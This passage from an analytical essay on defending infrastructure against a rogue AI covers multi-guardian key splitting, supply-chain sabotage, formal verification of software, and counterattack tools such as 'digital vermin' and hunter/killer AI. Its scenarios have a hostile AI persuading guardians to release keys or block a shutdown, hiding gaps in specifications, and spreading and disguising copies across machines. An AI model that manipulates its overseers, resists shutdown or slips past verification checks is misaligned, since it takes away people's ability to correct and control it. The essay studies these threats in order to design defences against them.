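A hostile AI may not need to decrypt someone's message if it can persuade them to read it aloud. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people side channels, meaning ways around a security protocol. They hypothesise that persuasion will not always work and that every attempt risks discovery. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* offers some support by arguing that physical laws limit what even an AI with unlimited computing power could do. Those laws may limit how well it could predict a human brain. But persuasion does not require exact prediction, since good salespeople persuade customers without it.

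In an experiment more than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. He often succeeded but sometimes failed. The results are weak evidence about superintelligence, because there were few trials and the "AI" was a person, but they suggest that a single guardian is not enough.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret among them. To split a key among four guardians, a company can give three of them random strings of bits and the fourth the XOR (⊕) of the key and all three strings. All four together can recover the key, but any three know nothing about it, for the same reason that a message encrypted with a one-time pad reveals nothing without the pad.

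If AIvan has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each guardian, and the results are independent, the chance of persuading all four is 0.3^4, or about 0.8 per cent. With ten guardians it is about 6 in a million.

The guardians' responses may not be independent, because a forged order from the chief executive or a convincing fake emergency might fool all of them. If one argument in ten works on everyone and each guardian independently has a 30 per cent chance of accepting any other argument, the chance of persuading all four is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^4, or about 11 per cent. With ten guardians it is still just above 10 per cent, so adding more than four hardly helps. The company would do better to choose guardians who work for different organisations, get their information from different places and confirm every request in person.

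AIvan may also try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.8 per cent chance of success, it would have about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The company therefore needs guardians to report attempts as well as refuse them. If AIvan approaches the four guardians in turn and gives up at the first refusal, and half of those who refuse also report the attempt, the company would hear about roughly half of all attempts. The chance of AIvan making ten attempts without a report would then be roughly 1 in 1,000.

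If every guardian must agree, the company loses the key when one of them dies. A 1979 scheme by the cryptographer Adi Shamir avoids this by letting, for example, any three of five guardians recover the key. But if an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each guardian, the chance of persuading at least three of the five is about 16 per cent.

Shared authority can even help the attacker when the defence requires people to act. If all four guardians must approve an emergency shutdown of an AI system, the AI only has to talk one of them out of it. With a 30 per cent chance of persuading each guardian, it has a 76 per cent chance of blocking the shutdown. It makes sense to require many people to unlock something dangerous but only one to switch it off, provided that switching it off by mistake does little harm.

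### Insiders, hardware and suppliers

A guardian may also betray the company without persuasion, for money or out of conviction. RAND warns that research secrets at AI companies can leak through conversations or a screen visible to others, though it considers the problem manageable. A short key can leak in the same ways. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that preventing well-resourced states from stealing an AI model may be impossible without government help. An attacker can get past a company's security without superintelligence, and a regional hospital usually has less protection than an AI developer.

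A supplier may deliberately weaken the equipment it sells. From 1970, the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. They rigged some of the machines to let them read customers' messages. The customers' own security practices could not protect them, because the encryption in those machines was weak.

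A rigged random number generator could ruin a one-time pad in the same way. Suppose the generator produces a terabyte of apparently random data from a hidden 64-bit starting number. AIvan then has to check only 1.8 × 10^19 possible pads. At a trillion a second, that would take about seven months. Shannon's proof would still be correct but would not apply to this pad.

Alice and Bob can reduce this risk by buying generators from several unrelated manufacturers and combining their outputs with ⊕. The result is truly random if at least one generator works correctly and the others cannot read or influence its output. Alice and Bob must still trust the device that combines the outputs, since its failure would break the defence, but it can be simple enough for people to inspect thoroughly.

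Software suppliers are harder to check. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping with XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems use. The volunteer who ran the project eventually trusted Jia Tan with control over new versions, and Jia Tan added a hidden way into servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in 2024 because logins were taking about half a second too long. An AI could use the same method on many projects at once. Keeping computers off the internet would not fully protect a company from this, because it still installs other people's software on them.

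### Which systems could live under these limits

These protections suit systems that change slowly and exchange little information, such as a substation that receives commands from a control room. If the control room sends 1,000 bytes a second, a one-terabyte pad lasts about 32 years, and an employee can deliver it by hand. A data centre link that carries 100 gigabits a second would use up the same pad in 80 seconds.

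The table gives examples of what operators could do and what they would have to give up.

| System | Possible protection | What the operator would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Key that approves software updates | Several guardians and a computer that never goes online | Time when a fix is urgent |
| Backups of hospital records | Copies on disconnected storage | Records added since the last copy |
| Safety equipment at a power station | A link that can only send readings out | Remote repair and adjustment |
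| Commands to substations | One-time pads with tags | The ability to add sites without delivering new pads |
| Card payments | Encryption of messages between banks and shops | Little, but the protection is only partial |

The one-way link can be an optical cable with a light source at the power station and only a sensor at the other end. Engineers outside can read a turbine's temperature, but neither they nor an attacker can send a command back along the cable. To change a setting, somebody has to travel to the power station.

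The delay in approving updates would often matter little. PHP's repair took 71 days from discovery to release, so an extra day to gather the guardians would have made almost no difference. The delay would matter much more if attackers were already using the flaw.

Operators cannot isolate payment systems, hospital booking sites and telephone networks, because these systems have to accept messages from strangers. Encryption would stop eavesdroppers from reading a malicious message, but the message would still reach the program it was meant to attack. The attack would then work only if the program contained a flaw, which engineers may be able to rule out with a machine-checked proof.

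## Software proved correct: capable AI writes the proof, a simple program checks it

Neither testing nor careful reading can guarantee that a program has no flaws. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system, have audited their code for decades. But in 2026 an Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine by connecting to it, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published this document to invite proposals for software with machine-checked proofs.

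Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws for every possible input. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes formal methods, the field that includes formal verification, as the "gold standard" for high-assurance software. Few companies use them, mainly because experts have taken so long to write the proofs. AI could change this by writing proofs that a simple program then checks, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

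### Why the checker can be simple

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One rule allows the step B if the proof already contains A and "if A, then B". Finding the right steps may take great skill, but the checker only has to confirm that each step obeys a rule. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each one, a blind search faces 10^50 possible sequences, while the checker reads 50 lines. The core of HOL Light, a proof checker, is only about 400 lines of code.

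The AI that finds the proof therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy. If it submits an invalid proof, at least one step breaks a rule and a correct checker rejects it. A company could use the most capable AI available, even one it suspects of being misaligned, as long as the checker works and the specification describes what the company needs.

Suppose a power company's control program receives requests to raise or lower a turbine's output, and no single change may exceed 10 megawatts. The engineers write a specification for a function called limit. For every whole number r that somebody might request:

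1. −10 ≤ limit(r) ≤ 10
2. If −10 ≤ r ≤ 10, then limit(r) = r

An AI writes this function: if r is above 10, return 10; if r is below −10, return −10; otherwise, return r. It must also prove that both clauses hold for every r, which is called the proof obligation. The proof has three cases, one for each branch. If r is above 10, the result is 10, which satisfies the first clause, and the second clause does not apply. The case below −10 works the same way. In the remaining case, the function returns r, which is between −10 and 10, so both clauses hold. The checker accepts the proof, which covers every request, including those no tester would think to try.

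If the AI forgot the branch for numbers below −10, it would have to prove that every number not above 10 is at least −10, which is false for −500. No valid sequence of steps leads to a false statement, so the checker would reject any proof the AI submitted. The checker would also reject a correct function if the AI failed to prove it correct. In that case the company would lose time but install nothing unsafe.

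Some errors are harder to see. The AI might write a function that returns r if its absolute value is at most 10, and otherwise returns 10 or −10, depending on the sign of r. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the absolute value of the lowest number does not fit. In the programming language Java, taking the absolute value of that number returns the same negative number. Since it is less than 10, the function would pass on a request to cut the turbine's output by more than two billion megawatts. Only one input in 4.3 billion triggers the error, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss it.

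The checker will reject this function if the proof has to use 32-bit arithmetic, but it will accept the function if the engineers set it to assume ordinary arithmetic. The error will then remain, because a proof applies only to the machine as the engineers modeled it.

### Programs that engineers have already proved correct

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs apart. An attacker who controls the kernel controls everything that runs on it. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The proof published in 2009 had about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of the kernel.

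The team proved that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification requires. This rules out many common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 cannot read or change another program's data without permission. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, 600 lines of low-level code and the compiler were correct. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, and can introduce flaws in doing so. The team later extended the proof to the translated instructions on some processors, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted on those processors.

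Another solution is to verify the compiler itself. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof, according to ARIA. In an independent test in 2011, researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. The errors they found in CompCert were all in parts that nobody had verified.

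DARPA tested verified software against human attackers in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers used seL4 and other verified components to rebuild the software of a small drone and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In one test, a team of hackers started with control of the helicopter's camera software and tried to reach the flight controls, but they could not get out of the camera's part of the system.

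That test complements the proofs because it could have exposed a wrong assumption about the aircraft that no checker would detect. It is still limited evidence, since the hackers had a fixed amount of time and none of the AI models available in 2026. The result is useful for other infrastructure because a small verified kernel was enough to confine the camera software, a large program that nobody had verified and that probably had flaws.

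### How much of the work AI can do

In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues asked off-the-shelf language models to write code for 12,504 formal specifications and prove that the code met them. ARIA reports that the models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny fills in many steps of a proof automatically, while Lean usually requires more of them to be written out. Bursuc and colleagues also looked at an easier Dafny task, in which the models received the code and only had to complete the proof. Success on this task had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

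These are high rates for work that used to require specialists. But most of the tasks are much smaller than a kernel, and the models start with a finished specification, which is often the hardest part to write. A model's training data may also have included similar problems. Galois, an American formal-methods company, is working with two partners on a test that uses industrial systems and includes a private "hidden exam".

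Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's programme in this area, reports a larger example in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library on nearly every computer, into Lean. The AI also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. According to *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?*, the theorem applies to any file smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and the AI needed little human guidance.

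The theorem is narrower than it sounds. It would still hold if the program just copied the file in both directions without compressing it. It also covers only files that the matching compressor produced, but a server that accepts files from strangers needs to handle malicious ones safely too. And the proof applies to the new Lean version, so it doesn't protect computers that still run the old C library.

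These results show that AI can now write proofs about real software without special training, which makes a large saving in person-years plausible. None of them measures how large that saving would be for a system the size of seL4.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want to use such proofs to control AI more intelligent than people, as well as to remove flaws. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that proof is the only way to guarantee that control, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible.

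Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into the hardware. A graphics processor would not run AI software without a valid proof, however the software got there, and a drone would not take off without one. They call the rules that govern such a device a provable contract. A second set of rules, the meta-contract, would control who may change the contract, for instance by requiring a vote.

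They expect the deployed programs to be mostly ordinary code, because neural networks, the technology behind current AI models, are too messy to verify easily. AI would discover a useful method, and other AI tools would extract it and rewrite it as code with a proof. People would keep control of the specification, with AI's help.

Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the processors that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their suppliers. They point out that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000".

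The proposal is much more convincing when people can state the rule in terms of a computer's behaviour than when the rule concerns the physical world. In one of the proposal's examples, a machine that makes DNA would need a proof that its product is safe for humans. That would require a mathematical model of how any sequence of DNA might affect a human body, which biologists do not have. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. His objection has less force against a proof about a login program, because that proof depends on how a processor handles instructions and not on the whole of physics.

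The hardware check also works only if nearly everyone adopts it. If one manufacturer sells powerful processors without it, a rogue AI or its owner can use those. By contrast, a hospital that installs a verified login program benefits even if no one else installs one.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has tried both the broad and the narrow approach. When it began Safeguarded AI in 2024, ARIA aimed to build a "gatekeeper". An AI would propose an action, such as a change to an electricity grid, with a proof that the probability of harm stayed below an agreed limit in a mathematical model of the grid. The gatekeeper would allow the action only if the proof was valid. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

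The programme changed course within two years. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped a plan to develop its own specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the abilities it wanted would probably arrive anyway. It moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. In May 2026, Ammann added in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with computer security.

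By December 2026 the programme had a total budget of £59 million and had committed £22 million to eight new security projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The projects range from confining AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group spends a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, and all specifications and proofs must be public.

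ARIA presents the projects as a test of whether AI can make such proofs practical on a large scale, so they are not yet evidence that it can. In its call, ARIA expected teams of two to four people to work for 10 to 15 months, so a project would take at most about five person-years, less than a fifth of what seL4 took. If a team verified something of comparable size and difficulty with that much work, and the attackers failed to break it, this would be strong evidence that AI has reduced the labour such proofs require.

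ARIA argues more broadly that defence has a natural advantage in what it calls pure cyber, attacks that consist only of sending data to a system. If engineers can specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". This contradicts the premise that a more intelligent attacker can always find another path, at least within what the proof covers. But by the estimate ARIA uses, pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest involves methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers' products, which proofs about a company's own software do not prevent.

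Kathleen Fisher, who directed HACMS at DARPA when it began, is now ARIA's chief executive. Her experience helps ARIA, but it also means ARIA is not a neutral judge of how much HACMS achieved.

### Where a proof stops protecting

The specification may be wrong. If the engineers in the turbine example left out the second clause, a function that always returned 0 would pass the check, and the turbine would ignore every request. People would soon notice that mistake, but a misaligned AI could look for gaps they would miss. It might write code that obeys every clause and also sends out passwords, if no clause forbids that.

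Even a simple specification can fail to rule out an attack. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A program that meets this specification would still let in an intruder with a stolen password, because the password is valid.

Ammann recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to place more of their trust in specifications and assumptions. Her programme is developing tools to help people question a specification, for instance by showing them strange behaviour it would allow. AI could suggest these examples, but the checker can't verify that advice as it does a proof. If people depend on AI to tell them what their specification is missing, a misaligned AI could hide a gap it intends to exploit. Ammann leaves open how much the approach will depend on AI being aligned.

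The hardware may also behave differently from the model. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows. An attacker who can do this may alter another program's data without the kernel's permission, even if the kernel's proof is correct. Engineers can extend proofs to the processor's design, and ARIA wants them to, because an attacker can still target any layer below the verified one. The first obstacle is that processor makers often describe their products in ambiguous manuals hundreds of pages long, and a proof needs an exact description.

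Timing can reveal secrets that a program never outputs. Suppose a login program compares a password with the correct one character by character and stops at the first mistake. It always gives the right answer, so it meets a specification that covers only its answers. But a guess with a correct first character takes slightly longer to reject. An eight-character password drawn from 64 symbols has about 281 trillion possibilities, while an attacker who can measure the delay precisely needs at most 512 guesses, 64 for each position. The program can avoid this by always comparing all eight characters, and engineers can prove that secrets do not affect which instructions it runs. Even then, some processors leak secrets through timing because of how they store recently used data.

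Most existing software has no specification, and nobody could write down everything that Linux's roughly 40 million lines of code are supposed to do. Verifying Linux at seL4's rate would take more than 100,000 person-years, and probably more in practice, because proofs have tended to become harder as systems grow. Protecting most old software with a small verified component, without changing the software itself, is more practical. A power company can put a verified gateway in front of a control system it cannot replace, or run an old program on a verified kernel that limits the damage the program can do, as the engineers did with the helicopter's camera.

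The checker could have a flaw too. ARIA expects such flaws to become more serious as AI writes more proofs, because an AI that is rewarded for accepted proofs will find any loophole in the checker, even if it isn't hostile. Engineers can verify the checker's own code, as they have for a version of HOL Light. They can also run every proof through a second checker that a different team wrote.

A more theoretical objection is that no general method can verify every program. This follows from the same result by Turing that rules out a perfect detector of harmful programs. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects many results of this kind but notes that they concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Engineers can choose which programs to verify. The seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind, and an AI that cannot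 prove its first version of a program correct can write another.

The objection matters more for AI models themselves. Großmann cites a result that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Current models have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody knows how to specify "does not want to escape" in terms of them. Proofs are therefore much better suited to the systems around an AI model than to the model itself.

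### What a data centre could prove first

The best candidates are small, have a clear purpose and stand between an attacker and many other systems. The table lists six, several based on targets that ARIA suggests.

| Part of the data centre | What engineers could prove | What the proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption routines | The results are correct and secrets do not affect which instructions run | Leaks from the processor |
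| Access rules | Only users and programs with permission can reach a resource | Permissions that somebody set wrongly |
| Kernel that separates programs | One program cannot read or change another's data without permission | Timing and hardware faults |
| Remote login | Nobody gets access without completing every login step | Stolen passwords and keys |
| Gate on an AI model's outputs | Every output passes through the required checks | Whether the checks recognise harm |
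| Permissions of an AI agent | The agent can use only the tools its operator has given it | Harm it can do with those tools |

Operators could start with the first two, because verified versions already exist. The Firefox browser uses encryption routines from HACL*, a verified library, and Amazon uses Cedar, a verified program that decides whether to allow a request. The kernel is harder because, although seL4 is available, its main proofs cover a single processor core, and a modern server has dozens. Moving a data centre's software from Linux to seL4 would also be a huge job, so an operator might begin with a few machines that do little except guard the others.

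Remote login deserves early attention because administrators log in to almost every server through the same protocol, SSH. A flaw found in 2024 in a common SSH program could give an outsider full control of a machine. ARIA says no existing system has a single proof covering the whole network-facing part of SSH, although researchers have verified several of the pieces such a system would need.

The last two rows are about AI that runs inside the data centre. An operator could prove that an AI model has no route to the outside world except through a series of checks. A misaligned model could then no longer avoid the checks by finding a forgotten connection, though the proof would not show that the checks work. Each of an agent's permissions can be a digital token that the agent cannot forge. An agent that maintains backups would hold tokens for the backup servers and none for the cooling system,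 so an attacker who took over the agent would gain access only to the backups.

Experts value this work but rank other measures higher. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would do most for the security of AI systems. Formal verification of security properties came ninth, behind better control over what AI agents may do (third) and hardware that protects data while a computer is using it (fourth). Gekker, Steratore and colleagues disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

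Linux, the drivers for AI processors, and the AI models themselves will probably stay unverified for much longer. An intruder could therefore still enter a data centre with a proven login program by another route. Installing verified software also does little about an intruder already inside, which somebody would still have to find and remove.

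## Narrow AI built to find and remove a rogue AI

A company can wipe an intruder from its own servers, but a rogue AI might have copies on thousands of machines that belong to other people. Participants who faced this situation in Smith and colleagues' exercise wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Vermeer, who helped write the report on that exercise, examined some possible counterattacks in a paper a month later, in November 2025.

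Vermeer assumes that prevention has failed and that a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will. He also assumes that the AI can keep running without people to maintain it, and that it threatens human life on a large scale and the survival of the American government. He considers only technical measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centres and trying to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks such measures would probably be critical to a full strategy. His options include two kinds of AI tool, one to delete the rogue AI and one to use up the computing power it needs.

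### Digital vermin

Digital vermin are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and run useless calculations on each one, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI. Vermeer adapted the idea from Edward Geist, a colleague at RAND, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation and running uncontrolled on real computers. Digital vermin would work like the programs criminals already spread to secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but on a huge scale and without producing anything.

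Suppose a rogue AI is the only program running on a server until nine copies of the vermin arrive. If the server divides processor time equally among the ten programs, the AI will run at a tenth of its former speed until it removes the vermin or moves elsewhere. Slowing the AI this way does not require understanding its plans, so the vermin are attractive to a defender who cannot work out what it is doing.

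Vermeer lists three requirements:

- The vermin must be able to break into new systems, stay there and run programs. He thinks this is achievable, because a rogue AI that had spread so widely would show that somebody could already build software with these abilities. He assumes that the AI has not protected its machines against the vermin.
- They must be able to rewrite themselves well enough to settle on unfamiliar machines and compete with the AI. He is unsure about this, since a sufficiently capable AI might adapt faster and wipe them out.
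- Ideally, they should have a kill switch that people can use after the crisis. He considers this optional, because stopping the AI may matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and the AI might find the switch and use it against the vermin.

The vermin would also slow down everything else on the machine, including a hospital's records system. People could design them to avoid hospitals, but the rogue AI could then hide there. The kill switch may also fail if the vermin keep rewriting themselves, because any copy that lost the switch would survive a shutdown and could keep spreading.

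### Hunter/killer AI

Hunter/killer AI would search for infected machines and delete the rogue AI from them. It needs the same ability to break into machines, which Vermeer again considers achievable. It must also be able to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and may have a lot of computing power, and it must stay under human control or be aligned with people.

Deleting a rogue AI takes more judgement than slowing it down. A narrow AI built to remove it might find a 500-gigabyte file on a university's server, with the processors working at full load. Both could come from the rogue AI or from a researcher's project, and the rogue AI may have disguised its files to look like the researcher's. A mistake would either leave the rogue AI in place or destroy the researcher's work.

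Vermeer doubts that a hunter AI can be both strong enough and controllable enough. The rogue AI acts without waiting for anyone's approval, so the hunter might need as much independence to compete, and it could then become a second rogue AI. A separate guardrail AI could supervise the hunter, though Vermeer warns that this might restrict the hunter so much that it loses.

A rough calculation shows how much a restriction on the hunters could matter. Suppose the rogue AI holds 10,000 machines. Each hour it adds 10 per cent to its total by taking over new machines, while the hunters clean 15 per cent. Its total falls by 5 per cent an hour, and after about seven and a half days only one infected machine is left. If the hunters have to wait for approval before each deletion, and so clean only 7.5 per cent an hour, the rogue AI grows by 2.5 per cent an hour and holds about 850,000 machines after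 the same period.

Vermeer mainly hopes that the hunters' greater computing power, with whole data centres to run on, would make up for such restrictions. In the example, running twice as many hunters would restore the original rate if computing power is what limits them. Vermeer similarly assumes that an AI's ability depends in practice on the computing power available to it. Extra computing power can compensate for having a second AI check each deletion, but if the hunters are waiting for too few engineers to approve deletions, doubling the number of hunters only makes the queue longer.

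The hunters also have to find every copy. If people switched them off with one infected machine left, and the rogue AI spread at the same rate as before, it would be back on 10,000 machines in about four days. The hunters could make reinfection harder by repairing the flaws that let the AI in, but they would then be changing other people's software as well as deleting files. Otherwise, people would have to keep the hunters running, and under control, for as long as a copy might survive.

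### RAND's verdict and two blunter measures

Vermeer compares these tools with two blunter measures. The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations, the walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The second is for the United States to try to shut down the internet. It could disable the internet's address system, make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic, or disconnect the buildings and undersea cables that link networks. But most of those companies are probably based abroad, more than 1,000 buildings link networks, and large technology firms also have private connections. A capable AI might find other routes, and people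 would lose the network they need to organise its removal.

Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but calls them "highly speculative". He suggests using the measures in layers, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown to stop any surviving copies from spreading and coordinating, and nuclear explosions only as a last resort. The order matters because tools that travel over the internet could not reach most machines after a shutdown. Even this approach might fail, so he puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning a joint response with other countries in advance.

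### LeCun's claim that the specialist wins

LeCun is much more confident about narrow defenders. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 discussion among AI researchers in which he argued that a machine built only to neutralise a hostile superintelligence "will win every time" if it has similar computing power, because "specialized machines always beat general ones".

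*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a fuller version of the argument, which LeCun had posted on Facebook. LeCun pointed out that a $30 toy can beat most people at chess. He argued that a narrow AI could use all its power to destroy the hostile AI, which would have to use some of its own to take over the world. LeCun labelled this post as not really serious, though he did not label the 2019 version that way. Because of the label, Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, did not answer the argument about narrow AI. He objected instead to LeCun's picture of a malevolent AI, arguing that an AI with some other goal could harm people as a side effect.

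If the hostile AI uses 80 per cent of its computing power to try to take over the world, a hunter with equal computing power can devote five times as much to the fight between them. But the AI could postpone its other plans and devote everything to survival until the hunters are gone. It could also write specialised programs of its own, such as one that only hides its files.

Chess is a poor guide to whether a narrow AI could find and remove a rogue AI. The board and rules never change, and a computer needs relatively little computing power to play better than any human. A rogue AI can move to new machines, disguise itself or persuade someone to help it. Narrow programs have beaten superhuman Go-playing AI by exploiting its particular weaknesses, but that evidence is also limited because Go has fixed rules.

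The rogue AI may also be specialized. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun describes human intelligence as "quite specialized". If human intelligence is not really general, a rogue AI need not be either. One that excelled mainly at hacking might be better suited to this fight than the narrow AI built to remove it.

LeCun made another argument in 2019 that does not depend on specialisation. He said that even a superintelligent machine is limited by physics and vulnerable to physical attack, and that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. Digital vermin rely on much the same idea.

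The replies in 2019 were mostly about whether people could trust the defender. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who agreed with LeCun, imagined "protector robots" that exist only to stop other robots from killing people, and thought they would make an attack too risky to be worthwhile. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called his proposal "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than an army, and would have authority only over AI systems, not people. Somebody would still have to enforce that limit. Even if the defenders respected it, deleting an AI from a hospital's server could harm the patients who depend on it.

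LeCun also suggested that if people can build an AI clever enough to defeat their attempts to set its goals, they can build an equally powerful AI to set those goals. He compared this to a training method in which one neural network produces fake images and another learns to spot them. Bengio replied that the networks that spot fakes tend to be biased, and that the method breaks down if the spotter stays fixed while the other network learns. If the same is true of hunters, people would have to keep updating them as the rogue AI changed and check after each update that the hunters were still under control.

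By March 2024, LeCun was predicting that everyone would have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter does. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says this assistant will be at least as smart as the AI that sends them. He thinks no developer will get far ahead, because others quickly copy each breakthrough. For example, he says others reproduced the Go-playing program AlphaGo within three months. His argument is closer to the case for trusted superhuman AI than to the claim that a narrow machine would win.

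### Turchin's narrow AI nanny

Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* describes how narrow AI could stop people from building a dangerous AI. Goertzel had earlier suggested an "AI nanny" that would watch over the world and delay superintelligence until people understood it better. Turchin objects that Goertzel's nanny would itself be superintelligent and therefore hard to control. His version would get its power from huge amounts of data and a government's resources, not from general intelligence.

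The plan has four steps. First, an intelligence agency of a nuclear power, most likely the United States or China, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and knows that it has one. Second, the government uses this advantage to take control of the world. Third, it sets up a global surveillance system, which Turchin calls AI police, to find unauthorised AI research and other sources of catastrophe. Fourth, it bans advanced AI research or lets it continue slowly along a safe path.

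Turchin does not recommend this plan, which he says could be dangerous and immoral. He would prefer countries to cooperate through the United Nations but thinks they are unlikely to do so without a warning, such as an approaching asteroid or a dangerous pandemic. A government that overestimated its advantage could start a world war, and one that succeeded might become totalitarian or corrupt. The advantage might last no more than a year.

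The plan also needs an intelligence agency that is ahead in AI. A commenter on *Narrow AI Nanny* who used to work in cryptography considers America's National Security Agency 20 to 30 years ahead of public research in cryptography. But the commenter sees no reason to think the agency has a similar lead in AI, because it has mostly recruited pure mathematicians. This part of the plan looks even weaker in 2026, given how prominent private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are.

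The proposal's most useful idea for dealing with a rogue AI that already exists is to install the defender beforehand. In a forum comment, Turchin, writing as avturchin, says that AI police would serve as the operating system for most computers. Such a system would not have to break into a machine to search it. But an attacker who took control of it could reach all of those computers at once, and so could a corrupt government.

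### Whether the hunter is still a tool

Vermeer counts the hunter as tool AI, but one that met his requirements would break into computers around the world and adapt to an opponent's moves. Keep The Future Human, an essay that opposes building full AGI, offers a more detailed test, based on whether an AI is autonomous, general and highly capable. The essay considers systems with just one of these features the least problematic, such as AlphaGo, which was extremely capable but could only play Go. Systems with two of the features carry more risk and take major effort to manage, and the essay opposes building any with all three.

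Digital vermin would have at least two of the three features, because they would act by themselves and be very good at breaking into computers. A hunter might need all three. LeCun's phrase "designed solely to neutralize" describes the hunter's goal, but a narrow goal can require a wide range of skills. To delete a rogue AI everywhere, the hunter might have to understand hospital servers, factory equipment and mobile phones, recognize the AI when it is disguised, and predict where it will go next. A hunter that could do all this would be an agent close to AGI, and people would have to align it like any other superhuman defender.

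People could keep the hunter closer to a tool by doing the parts of its job that require independence. The table shows how.

| Part of the job | A hunter that acts alone | A version closer to a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Breaks into each machine | The owner installs it before any crisis |
| Spreading | Copies itself | The owner's normal update system distributes it |
| Finding the AI | Judges what looks suspicious | Compares files with a captured copy of the AI |
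| Removing it | Deletes it immediately | Isolates the machine until an engineer confirms |
| Stopping | Has a kill switch that the AI might find | Expires unless the owner renews it |

The version in the right-hand column is similar to ordinary antivirus software. It would miss an AI that had rewritten its own files, and it could not search a machine whose owner refused to install it. But it could protect the hospitals and power companies that agreed to use it, without anyone having to release a self-spreading AI onto their networks.

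Governments would need either the owners' cooperation or a hunter that could break in to reach the remaining machines. A hunter that broke into Chinese computers without warning might look like an American attack, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on how to recognise it and what it may delete. Such agreements would also reduce the number of machines a hunter had to break into.

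## Whether preparation, computing power and time can make up for lower capability

Vermeer, Karnofsky and ARIA hope that a defender can make up for lower capability by having more of something else, such as computing power, copies or time to prepare. If Carlsmith's hypothesis is correct, this would not work against a superintelligence.

### What a defender starts with

A company that runs a network has four advantages over someone who attacks it from outside:

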